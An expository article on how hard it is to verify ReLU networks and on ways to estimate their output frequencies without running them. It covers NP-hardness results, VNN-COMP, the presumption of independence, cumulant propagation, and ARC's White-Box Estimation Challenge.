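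Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the certificate without showing that it could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active ReLUs instead. They also replaced a component that was supposed to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 but accepted everything in between. They showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output. It takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the small network belongs to an easy class.

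The problem is hard for narrow networks too. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete for networks four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. In their construction, the base-4 digits of that input encode the truth values of all the variables. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for width 1, and its complexity is open for widths 2 and 3. Limited precision doesn't make the problem easier either, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

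All these results concern finding an input that makes the network do something. A guarantee is a claim that no such input exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that checking such a claim is coNP-hard even for two-layer networks. One bad input is enough to refute a false guarantee, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of a true one.

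### Exact and approximate frequencies

Finding an exact frequency is at least as hard. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues divide the inputs into a finite grid and ask how many grid points violate a property. In their worked example, a network with two inputs should never give a negative output but gives one at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already shown that counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, a restricted type built from the values 1 and −1. Bournez and colleagues extend the counting result to networks of width 3 on a special discrete set of inputs, but it is not known whether the result holds for narrow networks over all inputs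 between 0 and 1.

These results are about exact counts. Sampling gives an approximate frequency, and the number of runs needed for a given error doesn't grow with the number of ReLUs. Finding an average is therefore at least as hard as checking a guarantee if the answer must be exact, but usually far easier if a small error is acceptable. Guarantees can't be relaxed in the same way, because an estimated frequency near zero is compatible with both no bad inputs and a few.

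### What a worst-case result says about one network

NP-completeness limits algorithms that have to handle every network. If P ≠ NP, any algorithm that always answers correctly must take more than polynomial time on some networks. This limit doesn't apply to one particular network and claim, because a program can simply contain the right answer, as it can for a single output. The hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and training may rarely produce anything like them.

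*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the hard cases do not all depend on precisely arranged weights. The paper starts with weights between −1 and 1 and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to each. Even then, no verifier that is always correct has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network. Soltanalian says this result does not establish that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

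It takes experiments to find out how hard it is to prove properties of trained networks. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Their tool still proved several properties, including that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The tool could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

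### What current tools can prove

Checks on the ACAS Xu networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 edition of the field's annual competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

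That percentage covers problems that researchers designed with these tools in mind and that the competing teams selected by vote, so it is not the chance of settling an arbitrary question about an arbitrary network. Many of the problems concern only tiny changes to one example, for instance whether changing each colour value in a picture by at most 1/255 can change the label. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 because the team that proposed them had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

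Verification tools can fail to finish even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. The competition's winning tool attempted 60,000 checks on them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and ran out of time on 2,994. On one classifier, it failed to finish 14% of the checks. When a check times out, the guarantee is still either true or false, and anyone who has to act on it needs a credence.

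Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues at TU Wien present a similar method for frequencies in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025). To calculate the probability that a network's output falls below any chosen value, they divide the inputs into regions where the network is linear, find the part of each region where the output is below that value, and add up the probabilities of those parts. For a ReLU network, the result is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial on a bounded box. For other densities, including truncated Gaussians, the method gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds, which more computation can tighten.

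The networks were small. One had three layers of 12 units and two random inputs, and another had layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and one random input. No test had more than three random inputs. The number of regions can grow roughly as $w^{nL}$, where $w$ is the width, $n$ the number of inputs and $L$ the number of layers. The network with layers of 12 units could therefore have roughly $12^6$ regions, or about 3 million, and a third random input would multiply that by 1,728. Daniel Kapla, one of the researchers, told TU Wien Informatics that ChatGPT is "much too complex for this method" (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, 2025).

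At these sizes, the bounds can be better than sampling. The researchers compared them with Monte Carlo estimates from 100 million runs. For the network that predicts diabetes progression, with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, the estimates fell outside the guaranteed bounds at 7 of 20 points on average. The bounds were tight enough in places to reveal sampling errors that were probably tiny, since an estimate from that many runs is typically off by no more than 0.00005.

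### "Just run it"

For a single known input, it is usually best to run the network, because a forward pass takes little compute. A credence about $y$ at (2, 0) is of little use to anyone who can calculate $y$ directly.

A guarantee covers far too many inputs to run them all. Each small picture in one of the competition's test sets consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single picture has up to $3^{3072}$ variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

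Many of the inputs that matter are also unknown when people have to decide whether to release a model. A company can't run its model on next month's prompts, and an attacker will choose theirs after studying the model. Running the model on each prompt as it arrives would reveal each output, but only after the release decision.

In long chains, where each output becomes part of the next input, even one run can be slow. A language model, for example, generally has to produce the first 9,999 tokens before the 10,000th. The theoretical limit is more severe. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, with exact arithmetic, a network four units wide that repeatedly receives its own output as input can carry out any computation that a computer program can. So no algorithm can decide, for every such chain, whether it ever reaches a given state. Running a chain confirms that it reaches the state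 if it does, but a chain that hasn't reached it yet may still do so later.

If a model controls real tools, running it to find out whether it will delete a database may delete the database. For a single output, we can compute the command without carrying it out. This doesn't work for a long task, because the model's later inputs depend on what its earlier commands did. A simulated environment can supply substitute inputs, but the run then shows how the model responds to those, and they may differ from the real ones.

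## Setting a first probability

People who can't run a network on all the inputs that matter, or haven't yet, still need a starting probability. They can look at how often similar networks show the behavior in question, work out what a network with random weights would do, or assume a default such as independence. We compare these starting points by estimating how often the small network's output $y$ exceeds 1 when its inputs are Gaussian. The true frequency is 5.0%.

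### Base rates and the choice of class

A base rate is the frequency of some property in a class of similar cases. If a company's previous language model gave a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 10,000, the same rate is an obvious first guess for its next model. This guess requires no access to the weights, and it reflects influences on the model's replies that nobody has thought of.

Choosing the class of networks is difficult, as it is with classes of inputs. Suppose we keep the small network's first hidden unit and its output weights, but let the second hidden unit have any two input weights whose squares add up to 1, as those of 0.6 and 0.8 do. On average over all such networks, $y$ exceeds 1 for about 9% of inputs. But the small network also belongs to the class of such networks with no negative weights in the first layer, and the average over that class is about 4%.

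The narrower class does better here because, without negative weights, the two hidden units tend to be active together, and the subtraction then cancels part of their effect. Rates within this class still range from 0, when the second unit is a copy of the first, to 11%, when its only input is $x_2$. Narrowing the class further would help, but would leave fewer networks to learn from.

ARC accepts observed frequencies for a model's inputs but not for its behaviour. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. ARC treats the two differently because training optimises a model's weights to look good to us, and nothing has optimised the world that way. Prompts written by an attacker are an exception.

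### Averaging over random weights

A random network is one whose weights are fresh random draws, before any training. If we feed one input to many random networks, their outputs form a distribution, and for wide networks this distribution is simple. Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units:

$$y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x).$$

Here $w_j$ holds the input weights of hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is its output weight. Fix the input $x$ and draw all the weights independently, giving each $v_j$ mean 0 and variance $c/n$. The output is then a sum of $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same way, with covariance

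$$K(x, x') = c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x')\big].$$

Mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived the limit for networks with one hidden layer in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996). Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deeper networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2018). They compute the covariance at each layer from the one before, so a short calculation replaces millions of random draws.

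We can calculate a first probability from a wide random network whose weights match the small network's in scale. In the small network, the squared input weights of each hidden unit add up to 1, and the squared output weights add up to 2. In a wide random network with the same totals on average, the output at $x$ has variance $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. At (1.3, 0.2) the variance is 0.865, so the probability that $y$ exceeds 1/3 is 36%. Averaging over Gaussian inputs as well gives a probability of $\tfrac12 e^{-\sqrt2}$, or about 12%, that $y$ exceeds 1.

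That is a reasonable probability for someone who knows the network's general shape and scale but has not read its weights. One problem for the small network is that two hidden units are too few for the central limit theorem to apply. At any input other than (0, 0), two random hidden units are both inactive a quarter of the time, which makes $y$ exactly 0, but a Gaussian gives that value zero probability.

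Greater width would solve this problem, but the 12% would still be an average over networks. If half the networks in a class always output yes and the other half always output no, the average is 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points for every network in the class. Wide random networks are less extreme, but however wide they are, their outputs at $x$ still vary from one network to the next with variance $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$.

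Someone who has not seen the weights is empirically uncertain about which network they have. If they have the weights and still answer 12%, they are treating known numbers as unknown, because that figure depends only on how the weights might have been drawn. They may not have time to do better. If the network has been trained, its weights are not independent random draws anyway.

### Symmetry and indifference

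A quick look at the weights can reveal a symmetry. In the small network, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are Gaussians with the same mean and variance, so exchanging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The exchange also turns $y$ into $-y$. This proves, without any integration, that positive and negative outputs are equally likely and that the average of $y$ is exactly 0.

$y$ is positive for about 32% of inputs, rather than half. Both hidden sums are negative for about 35% of inputs, which makes $y$ exactly 0, and the remaining 65% splits evenly between positive and negative $y$.

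Where there is no proved symmetry, people often divide their credence evenly because they see no reason to favour either side. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, shows how this can go wrong, using a deliberately bad rule that estimates any quantity as the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose someone applies this rule to the small network's two ReLUs at an input drawn at random. Each of the claims "both are active", "only the first is active", "only the second is active" and "neither is active" is either true or false, so each gets a probability of 1/2. Exactly one of the four claims is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

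### The presumption of independence

The paper proposes a different default. If we have estimates for the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but know nothing about how they are related, we presume that they are independent:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

If we later notice a relation, we revise the estimate. The same default for averages is $\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The two ReLUs are each active half the time, so the default gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, and these add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially this form in 2012. They argue that anyone who has to guess will almost inevitably use it, because we have no more reason to expect a positive correlation than a negative one.

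Their main example is estimating the number of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, up to a large number $N$. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, and the number 2 above it is prime with about the same probability. If we presume that the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, so we expect about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs.

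The two events are related, and we can correct for the relations we notice. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for odd prime divisors lowers the estimate. An odd prime $p$ can't divide both numbers, so the chance that it divides neither is $1 - 2/p$, slightly less than the $(1 - 1/p)^2$ that independence implies. The ratio of the two is 3/4 for $p = 3$, 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying these ratios by the factor of 2 gives about 1.37, and including the larger primes lowers the product to about 1.32. The corrected estimate is therefore roughly 30% higher than the first one.

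An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. It predicts one or two pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A miss of this size over such a short range is no reason to doubt the method.

The estimate can also be wrong because we have overlooked a relation. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit, and if we treat the pairs as independent, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 to infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. This calculation accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice an important relation. Anyone who relies on such an estimate therefore needs a separate credence about whether it is badly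 wrong.

The proof that $y$ never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1 covers every point in that square, so nothing else we learn about the network can overturn it. A presumption accounts only for the relations noticed so far, so it takes much less work than a proof, which has to rule out every relation that would matter, but we may have to withdraw it if we notice another one.

The method can be applied to computations too. SHA-256 is a public procedure that scrambles data into 256 output bits. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? There are $2^{256}$ inputs, far too many to try. If we presume independence at every step of the procedure, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each input produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. If we also treat different inputs as independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

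$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac1e \approx 63\%.$$

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because there is no formal standard for what counts as convincing. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

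### The estimate for the small network

The paper includes a small logic circuit with three input bits. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The circuit outputs 1 for 2 of the 8 possible inputs, or 25%. The estimate is too high because two of the gates share an input.

The small network has the same feature. To presume independence anyway, we need the mean and variance of each hidden unit's output. For a Gaussian $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and mean square $1/2$, so its variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$. The means cancel in the subtraction. The variances of independent quantities add, so $y$ would have mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we also treat $y$ as Gaussian, then

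$$P(y > 1) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.682}}\right) \approx 0.113,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $t$.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is more than twice the true value of 0.050. Both assumptions are false. $y$ can't be Gaussian, because it is exactly 0 for about a third of inputs, but this causes little of the error. Keeping the independence assumption but using the exact distributions of the two ReLU outputs still gives 0.108.

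The estimate is far off because it assumes the two units' outputs are independent. When the shared input $x_1$ is large, both units tend to have large outputs, which mostly cancel in $y$. The true variance of $y$ is therefore about 0.32, less than half of what independence implies. Tracking covariances corrects this error.

Strictly, the principle does not justify the 0.113, because it applies only when we know nothing about how two quantities are related, and $x_1$ appears in both equations. In larger networks the relations are harder to see but often weaker. A layer of 256 units contains 32,640 pairs. If the layer has 256 independent Gaussian inputs and random weights, the correlation between two hidden sums is typically about 0.06, so presuming independence is much more accurate for any one pair. But many weak correlations can add up, and training can create strong ones.

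### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

In an earlier example, each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to find the average score up to $2^{30}$. Mike Winer of ARC, who published the example in June 2026, wrote that mathematicians had proved its first assumption, that the scores average out to zero. The second assumption, that the scores of different numbers are uncorrelated, was unproved, but he wrote that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

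The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that determines how evenly the primes are spread. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof checkers.

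The proof does not establish Winer's second assumption. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the total of the scores, as Pilatte (2026), in *Improved bounds for the Fourier uniformity conjecture*, explains. Write $\lambda(n)$ for the score of $n$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the sum

$$\lambda(1) + \lambda(2) + \cdots + \lambda(N)$$

grows no faster than a constant times $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$. Independent coin tosses scored +1 and −1 would give a total of typical size $\sqrt N$. For $N = 2^{30}$ this is 32,768, which makes the average about 0.00003. We now know, then, that the total grows at most about as fast as it would if the scores were independent. This greatly strengthens Winer's first assumption, since the older prime number theorem says only that the average tends to zero.

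The scores can be correlated even if their total is small. For example, the total of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceeds 1, but each term determines the next.

The claim that nearby scores are uncorrelated is a separate conjecture, which Sarvadaman Chowla made in 1965. For two neighbouring numbers, it states that the average of $\lambda(n)\lambda(n+1)$ tends to zero. In April 2026, Pilatte still described the conjecture as wide open for two or more numbers. *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (Wang and Yi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved it for two numbers, but does not report a proof for three or more. The OpenAI manuscript is dated September 24, about two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

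Taken literally, Winer's assumption is false for some pairs of numbers. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so $\lambda(2n) = -\lambda(n)$ for every $n$. Winer remarks that learning that $\lambda(991{,}332{,}184) = -1$ doesn't change his guess for other numbers, but it implies that $\lambda(495{,}666{,}092) = +1$, because 495,666,092 is half of 991,332,184. We have to drop the assumption for pairs like these, but we can keep it for pairs with no such known link.

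Both theorems describe what happens as $N$ grows without limit, so neither gives the average for $2^{30}$ itself. Finding that average requires counting, which a computer can do in minutes.

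## Calculating an estimate from the weights

Treating the small network's two hidden units as independent gave an 11.3% probability that $y$ exceeds 1, more than twice the true frequency of 5.0%. The units are related because they share the input $x_1$, and the weights determine how strongly. Cumulant propagation calculates such relations layer by layer and uses them to produce an estimate without running the network on any input. Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. Wu and colleagues have since developed it for neural networks and compared it with sampling.

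### Summarising a distribution

Cumulant propagation takes a summary of the whole input distribution through the network, whereas a forward pass takes a single input. The summary consists of cumulants. Those of order 1 are the means of the quantities in a layer, and those of order 2 are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of order 3 and above are all zero for a Gaussian, and they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

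The general definition uses expected products. To find the expected product of several quantities, split them into groups in every possible way, multiply together the cumulants of the groups in each split, and add up the results. Two quantities can be split in two ways, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_j] + \kappa[X_i, X_j],$$

which makes $\kappa[X_i, X_j]$ the covariance. For a single quantity whose distribution is symmetric around 0, the same rule gives a fourth-order cumulant of $\mathbb{E}[X^4] - 3\,\text{Var}(X)^2$. For the small network's output this is $0.533 - 0.312 = 0.221$. The positive value means that $y$ has more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance.

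The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million cumulants of order 3 and about 183 million of order 4. Users of the method therefore have to choose a maximum order, $K$, and ignore cumulants of higher order.

### Through a weight matrix

Suppose the quantities entering a layer have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. After multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, the new means and covariances are

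$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}.$$

Cumulants of order $k$ transform in the same way, with one factor of $W$ for each of their $k$ indices. This step is exact for any distribution.

In the small network, the first matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so the covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Their correlation is also 0.6 because both variances are 1.

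### Through the ReLU

The ReLU step needs an approximation. At order 2, we treat the hidden sums as jointly Gaussian with the means and covariances just calculated. For a single Gaussian sum $Z$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, write $t = \mu/\sigma$, and let $p$ be the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi(t) + \sigma\,p(t),$$
$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)^2] = (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\,\Phi(t) + \mu\sigma\,p(t).$$

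The variance is the mean of the squared output minus the square of the mean output. Each hidden unit of the small network has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so its output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, as before.

The covariance between two different units is an infinite series:

$$\text{Cov}[\text{ReLU}(Z_i), \text{ReLU}(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}\,a_k^{(j)}\;\text{Cov}[Z_i, Z_j]^k.$$

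The numbers $a_k$ are the ReLU's Hermite coefficients, the weights used to write it as a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the Gaussian. The coefficient $a_1$ is the average slope of the ReLU. The slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so $a_1$ is also the probability that the unit is active.

In the small network, $a_1 = 1/2$, $a_2 = 0.399$, $a_3 = 0$ and $a_4 = -0.399$ for both units. The first term of the series is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.150$. The second is $\tfrac12 \times 0.399^2 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.029$, the third is zero, and the fourth is about 0.001. The total is about 0.180.

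In a deeper network, we would now multiply by the next weight matrix and repeat both steps until we reached the output. Here only the row (1, −1) remains. It gives $y$ a mean of $0.399 - 0.399 = 0$ and a variance of

$$0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.180 = 0.322.$$

If we treat $y$ as Gaussian too, the probability that it exceeds 1 is $1 - \Phi(1/\sqrt{0.322})$, or 0.039.

A version with $K = 1$ needs less computation. It tracks the mean of each unit but only the average variance of each layer's units. It gives the $i$th sum of the next layer a variance equal to that average times $\sum_j W_{ij}^2$. For the small network's output, this variance is $0.341 \times (1^2 + (-1)^2) = 0.682$, which gives the same estimate as presuming independence, 0.113.

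### Why 0.039 is still wrong

Including the covariance corrects the biggest error, but the new estimate of 0.039 is still about a fifth too low. The mean and variance of $y$ are exact for this network because the hidden sums are exactly Gaussian, so all the remaining error comes from treating $y$ as Gaussian in the last step.

For about 35% of inputs, $y$ is exactly 0, so all of its variance comes from the other 65%. Among those inputs, the typical distance of $y$ from zero is about 0.71, compared with 0.57 over all inputs. Treating $y$ as 0 for 35% of inputs and as a Gaussian with the larger spread for the rest gives an estimate of 0.051, close to the true value of 0.050.

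Adding a higher cumulant is the more general remedy, but it hardly helps here. The third cumulant of $y$ is zero by symmetry. The standard correction for the fourth is proportional to $t^3 - 3t$, where $t$ is the threshold in standard deviations, and this is zero at $t = 1.73$. Our threshold is 1.76, so the correction raises the estimate only from 0.039 to 0.040.

Wu and colleagues' order-2 algorithm keeps only the first term of the series for pairs of different units. In the small network, this lowers the covariance from 0.180 to 0.150, raises the variance of $y$ to 0.382 and gives an estimate of 0.053. This is closer to the truth than 0.039, but only because the variance is too large, which partly offsets the Gaussian's having too few extreme values. Correcting the covariance without also correcting the shape would make the estimate worse. Contestants later found the same thing in much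 larger networks.

### What power cumulants repair

In a wide random network, dropping the later terms introduces little error for pairs of different units. At a correlation of 0.06, typical for width 256, the second term adds about 2% to the first. As the width $n$ grows, correlations shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the later terms become negligible.

The shortcut fails for a unit's covariance with itself, which is its variance and doesn't shrink with width. For a unit with mean 0 and variance 1, the first term of the series gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU, but the true value is 0.341. Every unit in every layer would have a similar error, however wide the network was.

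Wu and colleagues solve this with power cumulants. Where a unit appears more than once in a cumulant, they work with a power of its output instead. At order 2, this means finding the average of $\text{ReLU}(Z)^2$ directly, as we did above, and getting the variance from it. At order 3, the cumulant that includes unit $i$ twice and unit $j$ once follows from

$$\kappa[X_i, X_i, X_j] = \kappa[X_i^2, X_j] - 2\,\kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_i, X_j].$$

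When $K$ is odd, the algorithm also tracks one summary number from the next order up, such as the average variance when $K = 1$. Wu and colleagues tested a version without these two adjustments. Its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and it was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Earlier covariance methods

Many of these methods are older than the comparison with sampling. Wu and colleagues trace them back at least to 1999, when Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian. Gast and Roth passed means and variances through whole networks in 2018, but left out the covariances between units. The series for those covariances comes from a 2024 paper by Wright, Nakahira and Moura. Most of this work was about how uncertainty in an input, such as measurement noise, affects a network's output.

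In 2022 Fischer and colleagues applied cumulants to networks and used them to train small models, including one that recognises handwritten digits, but they implemented and analysed only order 2. In 2026 Kuang and Lin calculated the covariances between different units exactly instead of cutting off the series. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, this extra precision makes little difference in wide random networks. They extend the method to any order, prove how the error shrinks, and measure whether the result justifies the computation it requires.

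### What Wu and colleagues proved

Researchers have studied networks of width $n$ with Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and variance $2/n$. An algorithm receives the weights and must estimate the network's average output over these inputs. Its mean squared error, averaged over random choices of the weights, must be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling inputs to make this estimate takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

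At a fixed depth, the basic algorithm takes time proportional to $n^{K+1}$ and has a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$. When $K = 2$, it takes about as long as $n$ forward passes, but its error is of order $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ for an estimate from those passes.

This advantage can disappear if the target error falls between two orders. Getting slightly more accuracy than order 2 provides requires order 3, which takes $n$ times as long. The first theorem therefore guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, with a running time of $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$.

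The second theorem relies on storing the cumulants more compactly. For $K \geq 3$, the $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$ can be rebuilt from about $n^{K-1}$ numbers, and the algorithm can work with those numbers throughout. This factorized version produces the same estimates but runs about $n$ times faster. It reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$.

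Both theorems require the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows, and the target error to shrink no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. They also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to it. The second theorem also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, so it doesn't cover rough estimates. Because the guarantee is an average over random weights, the error for an individual network can be larger.

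### Results at width 256

The theorems don't show how wide a network has to be before the method performs better. To find out, Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each configuration. They used the average over about 17 billion runs of each network as its true average, far more runs than the compute budget of any of the methods allowed.

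At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithms had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With 4 hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With 8, the version with $K = 4$ had a higher error than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. GELU and tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU.

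The loss of advantage with depth fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture about the error. They expect the mean squared error, as a share of the output's variance, to be at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K},$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $c_K$ depends only on the order. Going from 4 layers to 8 would then multiply the error by 4 at order 2 and by 16 at order 4. In their experiments the error did grow roughly like this in deep networks. Sampling has no such problem, because its error relative to the output's variance depends only on the number of runs.

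Raising the order can even make an estimate worse if the network is narrow and deep. A given network has a fixed width and depth, so raising the order won't always give an arbitrarily precise answer about it. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any method that avoids sampling can match sampling as the target error shrinks at a fixed width, or as the depth grows without limit.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, leaving out redundant ones that a better program could avoid. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. The post also explains that the algorithms depend on random weights because particular high-order cumulants that they ignore can become important in a trained network.

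The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

### A contest at greater depth

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these results. ARC conceded in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in its last layer, using any method, including sampling.

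ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether. This follows from its matching sampling principle, a conjecture set out by Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, which holds that reasoning from the structure of a computation can always do at least as well as running it on random inputs. (A stronger conjecture, that such reasoning can always do strictly better, turned out to have a counterexample, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported.)

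AIcrowd scored each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, so lower scores are better. In Phase 1, every entry that used less than 10% of the budget counted as using 10%. Above that level, extra runs don't improve the score of a plain sampling entry, because doubling the runs halves the error but doubles the share of the budget used.

The contest began with a warm-up round on 8-layer networks. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

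| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Forward passes the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | About 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | About 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 65,500 |

Phase 1 went against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. This is the best available evidence about the round as a whole, because the organisers had every entry and had hoped for a different outcome. They had set aside prize money for other kinds of ideas, and ARC had warned in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

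The details come from participants' write-ups, which are weaker evidence because only some contestants published anything, they chose what to reveal, and language models wrote much of the code and some of the text. The broadest survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, is also a participant's digest, made with a language model's help. It mentions a contestant who counted 864 entries with better scores than his own, nearly all undocumented.

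### How the published entries compared

One entry began with the organisers' example of covariance propagation, which scored $66.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Switching to an improved form of sampling lowered the score to $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, according to *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a write-up by Claude working with a participant.

That entry used two standard improvements. First, it ran every random input $x$ together with its opposite, $-x$, so that the inputs averaged exactly zero. In the small network, this pairing lowers the mean squared error by about 24% for the same number of runs. Second, it adjusted the inputs slightly so that their variances and covariances exactly matched those of the input distribution.

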